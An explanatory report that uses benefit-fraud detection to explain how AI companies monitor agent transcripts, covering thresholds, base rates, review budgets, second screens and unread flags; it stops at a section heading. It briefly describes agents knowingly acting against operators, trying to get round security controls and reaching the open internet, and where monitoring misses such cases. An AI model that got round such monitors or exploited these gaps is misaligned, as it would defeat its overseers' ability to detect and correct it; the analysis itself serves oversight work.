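# Alarm thresholds and limited human review: what benefit-fraud detection shows about monitoring AI systems

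## Flags, thresholds and review budgets

Fraud detection in a welfare system usually starts with a computer program and ought to end with a person. The program scores a large number of claims for suspicion and flags the highest-scoring ones for staff to examine. AI companies now use a similar process to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A program checks the record of what an agent did and passes suspicious sessions to people. In both settings, the problems being looked for are rare, so even a good program flags many cases in which nothing is wrong, and often flags more cases than staff can review.

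The general term for such a program is a monitor. It can be as simple as a single rule or a comparison of two lists. The monitor gives every case a score (a simple rule gives only yes or no), and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case. A flag is a reason to look at a case, and how good a reason it is depends greatly on where the flag came from.

### How a benefit agency finds suspect claims

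Data matching compares one set of records with another. In Britain the Cabinet Office runs the National Fraud Initiative, which compares records from councils, health bodies, pension schemes and others every two years. A pension still being paid to someone listed elsewhere as dead would be a match. The *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* says that the comparison is fully automatic and involves no decisions, and that each participating body receives a report of its matches and has to investigate them itself.

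An official writes a fixed rule in advance, such as one that flags any claim sharing a bank account with three others. The rule can work on a single set of records, and staff can always say why it flagged a particular claim, which helps when the claimant asks. But a rule catches only what its writer thought of, and organised fraudsters change their methods. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that "static rules are not always enough to detect complex fraud".

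A learned risk score comes from a statistical model trained on past cases with known outcomes. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to assess requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official description from December 2025, the model uses the details of a claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that a threshold on the risk score determines which requests are high-risk. DWP does not disclose how many requests score above it. According to a 2025 ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*,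 this was the only machine-learning model that the department then ran at scale in live service.

### Discrepancy, error and fraud

A data match shows only that two records disagree. One may be out of date, they may belong to different people with the same name, or both may be right because they cover different months. The Cabinet Office therefore forbids assuming fraud or error until a person has investigated.

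An error is a payment of the wrong amount without intent to deceive. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) divides errors by who made them. In a claimant error, the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and nothing suggests dishonesty. In an official error, the department, a local authority or the tax office acted wrongly, late or not at all, and nobody outside those bodies contributed to the mistake.

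Fraud and claimant error can look the same on paper, since the information is inaccurate in both and the overpayments may be equally large. DWP classes a case as fraud if the claimant could also reasonably be expected to understand the effect on the benefit, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Suspicion is enough for the department's statistics, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and DWP warns that its estimates are "not a measure of proven fraud". It also assumes fraud when a claimant does not supply the evidence reviewers ask for and the claim ends, though it looks at these cases again after four months.

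For 2025-26, the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) attributes £6.8 billion of overpayments to fraud, £2.0 billion to claimant error and £1.1 billion to official error. Nearly a third of the overpaid money therefore involved no suspicion of fraud, even on a broad definition of suspicion. The auditor would also count some of the claimant errors DWP records as official errors, for example when a claimant misstates income from another benefit but DWP's own files contain the right figure.

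A data match, rule or risk score can flag a claim that resembles earlier fraudulent ones or conflicts with payroll records. It can't establish intent, so somebody still has to find out what explains the resemblance or conflict.

### How an AI company watches its agents

An agent's session leaves a transcript of the instructions the agent received, the commands it ran and often the reasoning it wrote down. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the transcript and scores it for signs of misconduct, such as an attempt to get round a security control. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes such monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, as the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies.

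The distinction between discrepancy, error and fraud roughly applies to AI monitoring too. A flagged session may be odd but harmless. The agent may have made a mistake, such as deleting the wrong file because the instructions were vague. Or it may have knowingly acted against its operators' wishes. Operators fear this last case most, and, as with fraud, it is the hardest to establish from the record alone.

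Several monitors can run in sequence. The headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list activation probes (small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it runs), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Some monitoring happens while the agent is working, and offline monitoring checks transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports extending offline monitoring to most internal use of the company's most advanced agents.

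Automated screening comes before human review because there are too many transcripts for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for incidents in which models had reached the open internet. Of the 481 million transcripts, the search flagged 9.2 million for closer review, a little under 2%. At one minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 76 years to read the flagged transcripts. Anthropic used its own models for much of the closer review.

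Work on AI monitoring needs two further terms that benefit agencies have not needed. A control protocol is a set of rules for using an AI model safely even if the model is working against its operators. A trusted monitor is a monitor, often a weaker AI model, that its operators are confident is not working against them. DWP does not have to ask whether a data match can be trusted in this sense, because a data match has no interests that could lead it to favour a claimant. monika_j and Hobbhahn treat the monitor's trustworthiness as a claim that a developer must defend separately from the claim that the monitor would detect misconduct.

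### One monitor and 100,000 claims

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong through fraud or error. Its monitor flags 1,600 of the wrong claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 correct ones, for a total of 6,500 flags. The agency has enough staff to review 1,000 of them. These numbers are invented to illustrate the terms in this section.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
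| Monitor | Any rule, data match or model that scores cases for a suspected fault | The program that scores all 100,000 claims |
| Threshold | The score above which a case becomes a flag | A score that 6,500 claims pass |
| Flag | A case whose score passes the threshold | 6,500 claims: 1,600 wrong and 4,900 sound |
| Base rate | The share of all cases that really have the fault | 2,000 of 100,000, or 2% |
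| Recall | The share of faulty cases that the monitor flags | 1,600 of 2,000, or 80% |
| False positive rate | The share of sound cases that the monitor flags | 4,900 of 98,000, or 5% |
| Precision (agencies often say "hit rate") | The share of flags that are really faulty | 1,600 of 6,500, or 24.6% |
| Review budget ("audit budget" in work on AI) | The number of cases people can examine in a given period | 1,000 claims |
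| Second screen | A further check, by software or junior staff, that removes some flags before expert review | None so far; it would have to remove 5,500 flags to fit the budget |
| Random audit | Review of cases drawn by chance, to estimate what the monitor misses | 1,000 claims drawn by chance would include about 20 wrong ones |
| Default outcome | What happens to a flagged case that nobody has reviewed | Applies to 5,500 flags |

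The false positive rate is the share of sound claims that a monitor flags, and it is easily confused with precision, the share of flags that are right. With a false positive rate of 5%, three out of four flags are wrong, though someone who confuses the two measures may conclude that 95% are right. Sound claims outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so even 5% of the sound claims is more than all the faulty ones.

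Precision also depends on whether the agency is counting overpayments or fraud. If half of the 1,600 wrong claims among the flags are honest mistakes, the same monitor with the same threshold has a precision of 24.6% for overpayment and 12.3% for fraud. An agency that quotes the higher figure when discussing fraud overstates its precision by a factor of two.

Reviewers who read only flagged claims will never find the 400 wrong claims that the monitor missed, which is the reason for a random audit. DWP conducts one every year for its fraud and error statistics. For the 2025-26 estimates, its reviewers examined 13,043 randomly chosen claims, about 0.05% of those in payment on the benefits concerned, and in most cases questioned the claimant by telephone. The sample includes claims whether or not anything has flagged them, so it can pick up fraud and error that every other check has missed.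 However, a random audit finds fewer wrong claims per review. In the example, 1,000 reviews of randomly chosen claims would find about 20 wrong ones, of which the monitor would have missed only about four. The same number of reviews spent on randomly chosen flags would find about 246 wrong claims.

A second screen can reduce the number of flags that staff have to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example. Anthropic had a model go back over the chats and flag harmful biological content, which produced 1,197 flags. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. Reading the 30 helped check the sorting, but it could not serve as a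 random audit of the monitoring model, because the model had flagged all of them.

When a second screen wrongly discards a flag, the case never reaches a reviewer, but the monitor's own recall stays the same. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* raises this issue about Anthropic, which reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. If a second screen in the benefit example discarded a quarter of the 1,600 correct flags, the monitor's recall would still be 80%, but the recall of the whole system would be 60%.

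### What happens to the flags that nobody reads

Without a second screen, 5,500 flags go unread. If staff picked the 1,000 they read at random, the unread flags include roughly 1,350 wrong claims and 4,150 sound ones, and nobody knows which are which. Whether the agency ignores these claims, holds them or acts on them, it is making a choice, even if it never discusses it.

Ignoring these flags lets payments continue as though the monitor had never run. The 4,150 people with sound claims notice nothing. The public pays for the 1,350 wrong claims, and some of those claimants may suffer later too, because a person who has made an honest mistake keeps running up a debt that an early letter would have kept small. When a flag about an AI agent goes unread, the agent's misconduct may harm the company itself or an outsider whose systems the agent has entered.

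Holding a flagged claim means that no money moves until someone has reviewed it. DWP does this with advances, as BBC News' *Universal Credit* reported in 2023. People with sound claims have to wait, and advances are meant for people who cannot easily wait. The harm depends on the length of the queue. For high-risk requests that an employee then approves, DWP puts the median delay at one day compared with automatic approval. That is tolerable, but in the example, if 1,000 reviews take a month, the last of the 5,500 claimants waits five and a half months, even if no new flags arrive. An AI company can hold a session similarly. The monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause an agent partway through a task, and the user can resume it if the flag was false. The user loses time and also becomes a reviewer, perhaps without much training for it.

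An agency that acts on unread flags treats each one as a finding and stops the benefit or sends a bill, as the Australian government did in the scheme known as Robodebt. This is cheap for the agency, at least at first, and it deals with the 1,350 wrong claims. It also leaves some 4,150 people to prove that they have done nothing wrong, often when they no longer have the records to do so. The equivalent for an AI agent is a monitor that automatically ends the session or closes the account, even when the user's work was legitimate.

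The defaults available for an unreviewed flag depend on when the monitor runs. DWP scores an advance before paying it, so it can hold the payment. Offline monitoring starts after the agent has finished. The company can still investigate or withdraw the agent's access, but it can't recover what the agent deleted or sent out. Until somebody reads the flag, the company is in effect ignoring it.

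## How base rates and costs determine a threshold

An agency with 5,500 unread flags can shorten the queue by raising its threshold, but it will then miss more of the wrong claims. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common wrong claims are and what each kind of mistake costs.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, converts recall (the probability of a flag given a fault) into precision (the probability of a fault given a flag). Write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Then b × R is the share of all cases that are faulty and flagged, and (1 − b) × F is the share that are sound and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

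precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

In the example of 100,000 claims, this gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 24.6%. Now suppose only 100 of the claims are wrong (a base rate of 0.1%), while recall and the false positive rate stay at 80% and 5%.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 1,600 | 80 |
| False flags | 4,900 | 4,995 |
| All flags | 6,500 | 5,075 |
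| Precision | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Wrong claims found by reviewing 1,000 flags at random | about 246 | about 16 |

Wrong claims are now twenty times rarer, but the number of flags has fallen by only 22%, because most flags were already on sound claims. A manager who watched only the length of the queue could easily miss that a much smaller share of the flags are now on wrong claims.

For half its flags to be correct, the monitor could raise only 80 false flags among 99,900 sound claims. That is a false positive rate of about 0.08%, about one-sixtieth of its current rate. Better recall would barely help, since catching all 100 wrong claims would raise precision only from 1.6% to 2.0%.

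The calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by R/F, which here is 16. At a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 1:49 to 16:49. At 0.1%, they rise from 1:999 to 16:999. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but in the second a fault was much less likely before the flag.

A second screen further raises the odds that a flag is correct. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of university lecture slides, adds a second test with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, which multiplies those odds by 14. Applied to the 5,075 flags above, such a screen would leave 56 correct flags and about 250 false ones, a precision of 18%. This calculation holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently, which Vrieze calls ideal but rare. For example, two monitors that rely on the same faulty payroll record will both flag the same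 innocent claimant.

Even a good second check can leave most flags false. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, cite 1991 estimates for companies that tested their employees for HIV, about 0.3% of whom were infected. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the more conclusive confirmatory test had a 13% probability of being infected.

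### Rare disorders and rare intrusions

Psychologists faced this problem decades before AI monitoring existed. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) asked what a psychological test adds to knowing how common a condition is. They argued that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They could not judge most published tests by this standard because the publications almost never gave base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), Meehl and Rosen also noticed that colleagues confused what this report calls recall and precision.

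When a condition is rare, a test can be less accurate than assuming that nobody has it. In the claims example with a base rate of 0.1%, declaring every claim sound is right 99.9% of the time, while the monitor is right 95.0% of the time. At a base rate of 2%, the monitor is still less accurate, at 94.7% versus 98%. Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag removes an error and each false flag adds one, so the monitor is more accurate only if more than half its flags are correct.

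Vrieze's figures for a scale from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, fit this exactly. When 16% of people had the condition, assuming that nobody had it was correct for 84% of them. The lower of two cutoffs had a precision of 38% and classified 74% of people correctly. The higher cutoff had a precision of 50% and classified 84% correctly, the same as assuming that nobody had the condition. When 45% had the condition, both cutoffs were correct far more often than that assumption.

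Meehl and Rosen's standard is useful for checking a test publisher's claims, but it is a poor way to decide whether to use a monitor because it treats a missed fault and a false flag as equally bad. Airports screen bags for explosives even though assuming that a bag contains no bomb would almost always be correct. Swets and colleagues also consider the overall percentage of correct decisions a goal of little use, since it ignores the balance between the two kinds of correct decision.

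In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The example is a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The site produces a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 records in a million show signs of a break-in, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

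With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision at this site is 66%. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate reduces it far more. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false flags a day against at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. An officer could perhaps still read 102 flags a day, but Axelsson doubts that anyone would keep taking them seriously. There were no experiments on security staff to settle this, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its warnings were false.

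Axelsson acknowledges that the figure of two intrusions a day is a guess, and the calculation treats all intrusions as equally easy to detect. Axelsson also compared the requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to what the imagined site needed. Those results are a quarter of a century old and are poor evidence about current software, but the arithmetic still holds. Axelsson expected the base rate to fall further, because faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionately more intruders. Erbacher and colleagues later returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called for researchers to analyse false positives as closely as correct detections.

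Even experts neglect base rates. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found that many surgeons did so, to varying degrees, when answering clinical scenarios. In one scenario, the prior probability of a fracture of the scaphoid, a bone in the wrist, was 5%. After a positive scan with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 25%, the probability of a fracture is still only about 15%.

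### What changes when the threshold moves

Faulty claims tend to score higher than sound ones, but their scores overlap. A threshold within the overlap misses some faulty claims and flags some sound ones. Lowering it raises both recall and the false positive rate.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. It plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. Very strict thresholds, which flag almost nothing, are at the bottom left, and very lenient ones, which flag almost everything, are at the top right. A better monitor has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves the agency to another point on its current monitor's curve.

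Swets and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with breast screening. If radiologists call women back when the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and call back 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a threshold of 2%, they might find 95 of every 100 cancers and call back 50 of every 100 healthy women.

The next table does the same for the 100,000 claims. The scores of sound and faulty claims are assumed to follow separate bell curves of the same width. The middle row shows the monitor's original threshold.

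| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Flags (precision) at base rate 2% | Flags (precision) at base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 46% | 0.5% | 1,410 (65%) | 546 (8.4%) |
| Original | 80% | 5% | 6,500 (24.6%) | 5,075 (1.6%) |
| Lenient | 95% | 20% | 21,500 (8.8%) | 20,075 (0.5%) |

At a base rate of 2%, going from the original threshold to the lenient one adds 15,000 flags, of which 300 are right. That is 2%, the same rate staff would expect if they picked claims at random. The average precision of 8.8% doesn't show this, because the high-scoring claims pull it up. An agency deciding whether to lower its threshold therefore needs to know how often the additional flags would be right.

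People often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve in the table has an area of about 0.96 at either base rate, even though the original threshold gives a precision of 24.6% at one and 1.6% at the other. *Dangerous predictions* (Bokhari, 2014), a thesis on forecasting violence and crime, criticises the misuse of this measure when base rates are low and recommends giving more weight to precision and its counterpart for negative results.

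If an organisation doesn't set a threshold, its staff will each set their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians checked them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with another imaging method. The technicians' false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, which means some reported cracks in nearly every specimen that had none. Their skill also varied, but Swets and colleagues interpret the range of false positive rates as a complete lack of control over thresholds.

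### When a case is worth reviewing

Let p be the probability that a particular case is faulty, C the cost of reviewing it and B the benefit of catching a fault. A review costs C whatever it finds, and on average it gains p × B. It is worth doing when p × B is greater than C, that is, when

p > C / B

Suppose a review costs £50 in staff time and catching a wrong claim saves £1,000. The review threshold is then a 5% probability that the claim is wrong. The agency breaks even if nineteen reviews in twenty find nothing, so low precision does not by itself make reviews wasteful.

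At a base rate of 2%, the original threshold in the table is about right, because a claim that only just passes it has a slightly more than 5% chance of being wrong. Reviewing all 6,500 flags would cost £325,000 and save £1.6 million. If the base rate were 0.1%, with the same monitor, costs and threshold, the agency would spend about £254,000 to save £80,000. To review only claims with a more than 5% chance of being wrong, it would have to raise the threshold until recall fell to 36% and the false positive rate to 0.23%. The monitor would then flag about 264 claims, including 36 that were actually wrong.

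The rule identifies 6,500 reviews that are worth their cost, but an agency with staff for only 1,000 still has to choose among them. The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, the average benefit halves and the threshold doubles to 10%.

Holding a payment during the review adds a cost. If the delay does harm D to a claimant whose claim is sound, the threshold becomes (C + D) / (B + D). If D is £100, the threshold rises from 5% to 13.6%. An agency that holds payments should therefore flag fewer claims than one that keeps paying during the review.

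### When to act without a review

Acting on a flag without a review gains B if the case is faulty and does harm H if it is sound. On average it gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger than the loss only when

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose again that stopping a wrong payment saves £1,000, and that stopping a correct one does £4,000 of harm through missed rent, expensive borrowing and the work of an appeal. The action threshold is then 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. If the agency acted on all 6,500 flags at the 2% base rate, it would save £1.6 million and do £19.6 million of harm. Acting on every flag at the strict threshold in the table would also do more harm than good, because its precision of 65% is below 80%.

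One threshold cannot serve both purposes. If the agency uses 5% for both, it acts against thousands of people whose claims are sound. If it uses 80% for both, it flags about 380 wrong claims and 37 sound ones, and nobody looks at the other 1,620 wrong claims. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about two of the 100,000 claims would pass the 80% threshold, so the agency could safely act on almost no claims automatically.

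Both rules are cases of a general formula that Swets and colleagues take from signal detection theory. The best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the odds against a fault, (1 − b) / b, multiplied by a ratio of costs to benefits. The slope at a given score is how many times as common that score is among faulty cases as among sound ones. For a review, the ratio is £50 lost on a sound claim to £950 gained on a faulty one. For action, it is £4,000 to £1,000. At a base rate of 2%, a score must be 2.6 times as common among faulty claims to justify a review and 196 times as common to justify action. At 0.1%, the figures are 53 and about 4,000.

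American law schools have long used two thresholds, according to Swets and colleagues. A school computes an index from each applicant's grades and admission test score. By default, it admits applicants above one index value and rejects those below another, and a committee reads the applications in between more closely. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the problem that when few users are hackers, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless.

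The 80% threshold compares acting with doing nothing. If a reviewer is available, the agency should instead compare acting immediately with reviewing first. A review costs £50 (C) and avoids the harm to sound claimants, so acting without one is worthwhile only when the expected harm, (1 − p) × H, is less than C. In the example, that requires a probability above 98.75%. The 80% threshold applies when no review is possible or a review would come too late to help.

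These results depend on what the agency includes in H. If it counts only £100 for its own paperwork on each wrongly stopped payment, the action threshold falls to 9%, and acting on every flag appears to make a profit of £1.1 million. Each claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped still bears the other £3,900, which the agency's accounts leave out.

Vrieze uses the example of a patient with a 1% probability of suicide to show how much a decision can depend on the values chosen for costs. In one invented table, needless hospitalisation has a cost of 100 units and failing to hospitalise a patient who then dies has a cost of 225, so the doctor should not hospitalise the patient. In another, the costs are 1 and 1,000, so the doctor should. In this report's terms, the action threshold is 31% in the first table and 0.1% in the second. Vrieze also asks whose costs should count and how to weigh them,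 which cannot be decided by formula.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Both rules require a probability, and many monitors do not produce one. A model may give claims scores between 0 and 1 that rank them sensibly but are not probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 turn out to be faulty.

A good ROC curve is no evidence that scores are calibrated, because the curve depends only on their order. Squaring every score would leave the curve unchanged, but a claim that scored 0.8 would now score 0.64 and fall below the action threshold. Scores that are too high do more damage. If only 40% of the claims that score 0.8 are faulty, acting on them loses an average of £2,000 per claim, based on the costs above.

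A common source of such mistakes is a training sample in which faults are much more frequent than in real life. Developers often build such samples deliberately, because a model learns little from a handful of faulty cases. Swets and colleagues describe a prediction rule for breast cancer developed on 100 cases, half of them malignant. Suppose the benefit monitor was trained on a similar half-and-half sample and gives a claim an 80% probability of being wrong, or odds of 4 to 1. In a population where 2% of claims are wrong, the actual odds are 4 to 49, which is a probability of 7.5%. Where 0.1% are wrong, the probability is 0.4%. The claim should be reviewed in the first population but not in the second, and neither probability is high enough to justify acting on the claim without a review.

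To check calibration, an agency can sort claims into bands by score, review a random sample from each band and compare the results with the scores. This includes low-scoring claims, which staff would not normally see. Reviewers need to reach their verdicts without relying on the score. Swets and colleagues warn that in medicine, if doctors use a scan to help decide who is ill and then judge the scan against those decisions, it will look more accurate than it is.

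Verdicts can also be wrong for other reasons. DWP's initial fraud labels include some claimants who only failed to send in evidence. A model trained on those labels could be well calibrated for predicting who fails to reply, and the agency might mistake its scores for probabilities of fraud.

### Moving a monitor to a new population

A threshold that suits one population can be badly wrong for another. In Vrieze's hypothetical example, two clinics use the same test. At the first, 1% of patients have the disorder, and a patient who tests positive has an 8% probability of having it. At the second, 25% have it, and the probability is 74%. *MMSE in primary care practice* (2025) describes a real example involving a brief test of memory and thinking that doctors use to screen for dementia. Positive results are less reliable in primary care than in specialist clinics because fewer of the patients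 are impaired. The base rate can also change when a benefit check expands from a pilot to a national rollout, as one in Britain has.

In HIV testing, both the base rate and the costs changed. Manufacturers chose the thresholds of early tests for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Doctors then used the same thresholds to diagnose people. The groups tested ranged from low-risk blood donors, with about 30 infections per 100,000 people, to visitors to methadone clinics, with about 45,000. Swets and colleagues calculate that if the costs had been the same for every group, the best threshold would have ranged from the point where the ROC curve has a slope of about 3,000, for the donors, to the point where the slope is near 1, for the clinic visitors.

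If only the base rate has changed, an agency can correct for it with the odds calculation above, but often recall and the false positive rate change too. Swets and colleagues note that prediction rules lose accuracy on people who differ substantially from those in the original sample. Some rules for predicting violence have failed when researchers tried them on new groups. The faults can also change. In a US military-funded evaluation that Axelsson discusses, the recall of intrusion detectors fell sharply on attacks unlike those their designers had seen.

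The agency also has to estimate the new base rate, and a random audit does this poorly when wrong claims are rare. If 0.1% of claims are wrong, an audit of 1,000 claims will find one wrong claim on average, and more than a third of such audits will find none. Finding none is consistent with a base rate of about 0.3%, at which the original threshold would have a precision of 4.6%, nearly enough to justify reviewing an average flag. It is also consistent with a base rate of 0.03%, at which the precision would be 0.5% and the agency would spend about £10,000 on reviews for each wrong claim it caught.

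## How to divide a fixed number of reviews

At a base rate of 2%, 6,500 reviews would be worth their cost, but the agency has staff for only 1,000. If the staff pick flags at random, they find about 246 wrong claims. With the same monitor, they can find about 750 if they choose the right flags.

### Ranking by expected benefit

The expected benefit of a review is the probability that the claim is wrong multiplied by the amount that catching it would save. A claim with a 30% chance of being wrong and £5,000 at stake has an expected benefit of £1,500, so it should come before a claim with an 80% chance and £1,000 at stake. The agency sorts its flags by this figure, and staff work down the list until their time runs out. If some reviews take much longer than others, it should sort by expected benefit per hour instead. (A later section describes how DWP ranked its flags on Carer's Allowance,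 a benefit for unpaid carers.)

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that this order is best even if nobody knows in advance how many cases staff will get through. Staff are at least as likely to reach a case as any below it on the list, so swapping a valuable case with a less valuable one below it cannot raise the expected total.

In the running example, every wrong claim is worth £1,000, so ranking by expected benefit gives the same order as ranking by probability. The next table uses the earlier bell curves at the 2% base rate.

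| Claims reviewed, highest scores first | Wrong claims found | Precision so far | Chance that the next claim is wrong | Net gain from one more review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 444 | 89% | 75% | £700 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 75% | 50% | £450 |
| 2,000 | 1,101 | 55% | 25% | £200 |
| 4,000 | 1,417 | 35% | 10% | £50 |
| 6,500 | 1,600 | 25% | 5% | about zero |

Economists call the last column the shadow price of a review. It is what the agency would gain if it could do one more review, after paying the £50 in staff time. With a budget of 1,000, the shadow price is about £450, because every review spent on one claim is a review that another promising claim doesn't get. The rule for when to review, p > C / B, becomes

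p > (C + λ) / B

where λ is the shadow price. The review threshold rises from 5% to 50%. If the agency could do all 6,500 reviews, λ would fall to about zero and the threshold would return to 5%.

As with the lenient threshold earlier, average precision is a poor guide to the next cases. About 75% of the first 1,000 reviews find a wrong claim, but only about 50% of the next 100 would. An agency deciding whether to hire more reviewers can estimate this lower rate from the lowest-ranked cases it has already reviewed. Judging managers on precision gives them a reason to review too few cases. Stopping after 500 reviews would raise precision to 89% but miss 308 wrong claims that staff had time to catch.

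A monitor can also be accurate over the whole list but mediocre at the top, the only part that staff review. Vanderschueren and colleagues compared two kinds of model on 14 data sets from fraud detection, lending and marketing, assuming that staff could typically handle about 100 cases. They trained a conventional model to estimate a probability for every case, and another to put the right cases at the top. The conventional model was slightly better on a standard measure of precision across the whole list, though both scored 0.94 after rounding. But among the cases that staff could expect to reach, its precision averaged 50%, against 66% for the ranking model. Results varied widely between data sets.

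### When flags arrive faster than reviews

So far the 6,500 flags have been a single batch. If 6,500 new ones arrive every month and staff review 1,000, the backlog grows by 5,500 a month and reaches 66,000 after a year. If staff take flags in order of arrival, a claimant flagged at that point waits five and a half years. If they work by rank instead, they reach the highest-ranked flags quickly and leave the rest to the default outcome.

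A queue can be slow even when staff can keep up on average. In the simplest textbook model, flags arrive at random at a steady average rate, review times vary at random, and a single reviewer takes the flags in order. The mean time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

We can treat the team as one reviewer who completes 1,000 cases a month. With 500 flags a month, the average time from flag to completed review is about an hour and a half. With 900 it is seven hours, with 990 three days, and with 999 a month. Going from 990 to 999 flags adds 27 days because staff who are almost always busy have little time to catch up after falling behind. At 1,000 or more, there is no stable average. Real delays are often longer than the formula gives, since flags tend to come in batches, as the National Fraud Initiative's matches do.

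The right number of flags depends on how busy the reviewers are, so a fixed threshold works badly when their workload changes. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem for social media. In 2023 Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a reviewer only if the harm a review is expected to prevent exceeds the harm from lengthening the queue, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. A benefit agency could set the shadow price of a review at £1 per waiting case, so that the price rises and falls with the backlog. A flag with an expected benefit of £300 would then join a queue of 200 but not a queue of 400.

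Lykouris and Weng simulated a system in which the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. Their rule stayed close to the benchmark throughout. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to changes in staffing and arrivals but not to the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right, however long the queue.

### Adding a second screen

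Suppose the agency runs a second check on its 6,500 flags, and the check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 1,440 correct flags and 490 false ones. Precision rises from 24.6% to 74.6%, and the whole system's recall falls from 80% to 72%.

The remaining 1,930 flags are still almost twice the review budget, but they include many more wrong claims than the monitor's 1,930 highest-scoring claims, which would include only about 1,080. The second screen does better because it adds new information, whereas raising the threshold only applies a stricter cutoff to the same scores. If staff read 1,000 of the 1,930 flags at random, they would find about 746 wrong claims, roughly as many as they would find by ranking claims on the monitor's score without the second screen. They would find more if they also ranked the remaining flags.

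These figures again assume that the two checks err independently. Suppose instead that a mistake in payroll records causes half of the 4,900 false flags. The second screen uses the same records, so it keeps all 2,450 of those flags, along with 10% of the other 2,450. That leaves 2,695 false flags, and precision is 35%. Testing the screen on ordinary claims might not reveal the problem. It could keep 10% of all sound claims, as its developers promised, and still keep 55% of the sound claims that the monitor had flagged. An agency should therefore test a second screen on claims that the first check has flagged.

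Shared errors on wrong claims, by contrast, do not reduce recall further when both the monitor and the screen must flag a claim before it reaches a reviewer. A screen that recognises 90% of the 2,000 wrong claims misses 200. If all 200 are among the 400 that the monitor had already missed, the screen discards no correct flags and recall stays at 80%. If the monitor had flagged all 200, recall falls to 70%. Shared errors matter more when the agency adds a second monitor to find the wrong claims that the first one missed, because the second then finds few of them.

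### Using two thresholds

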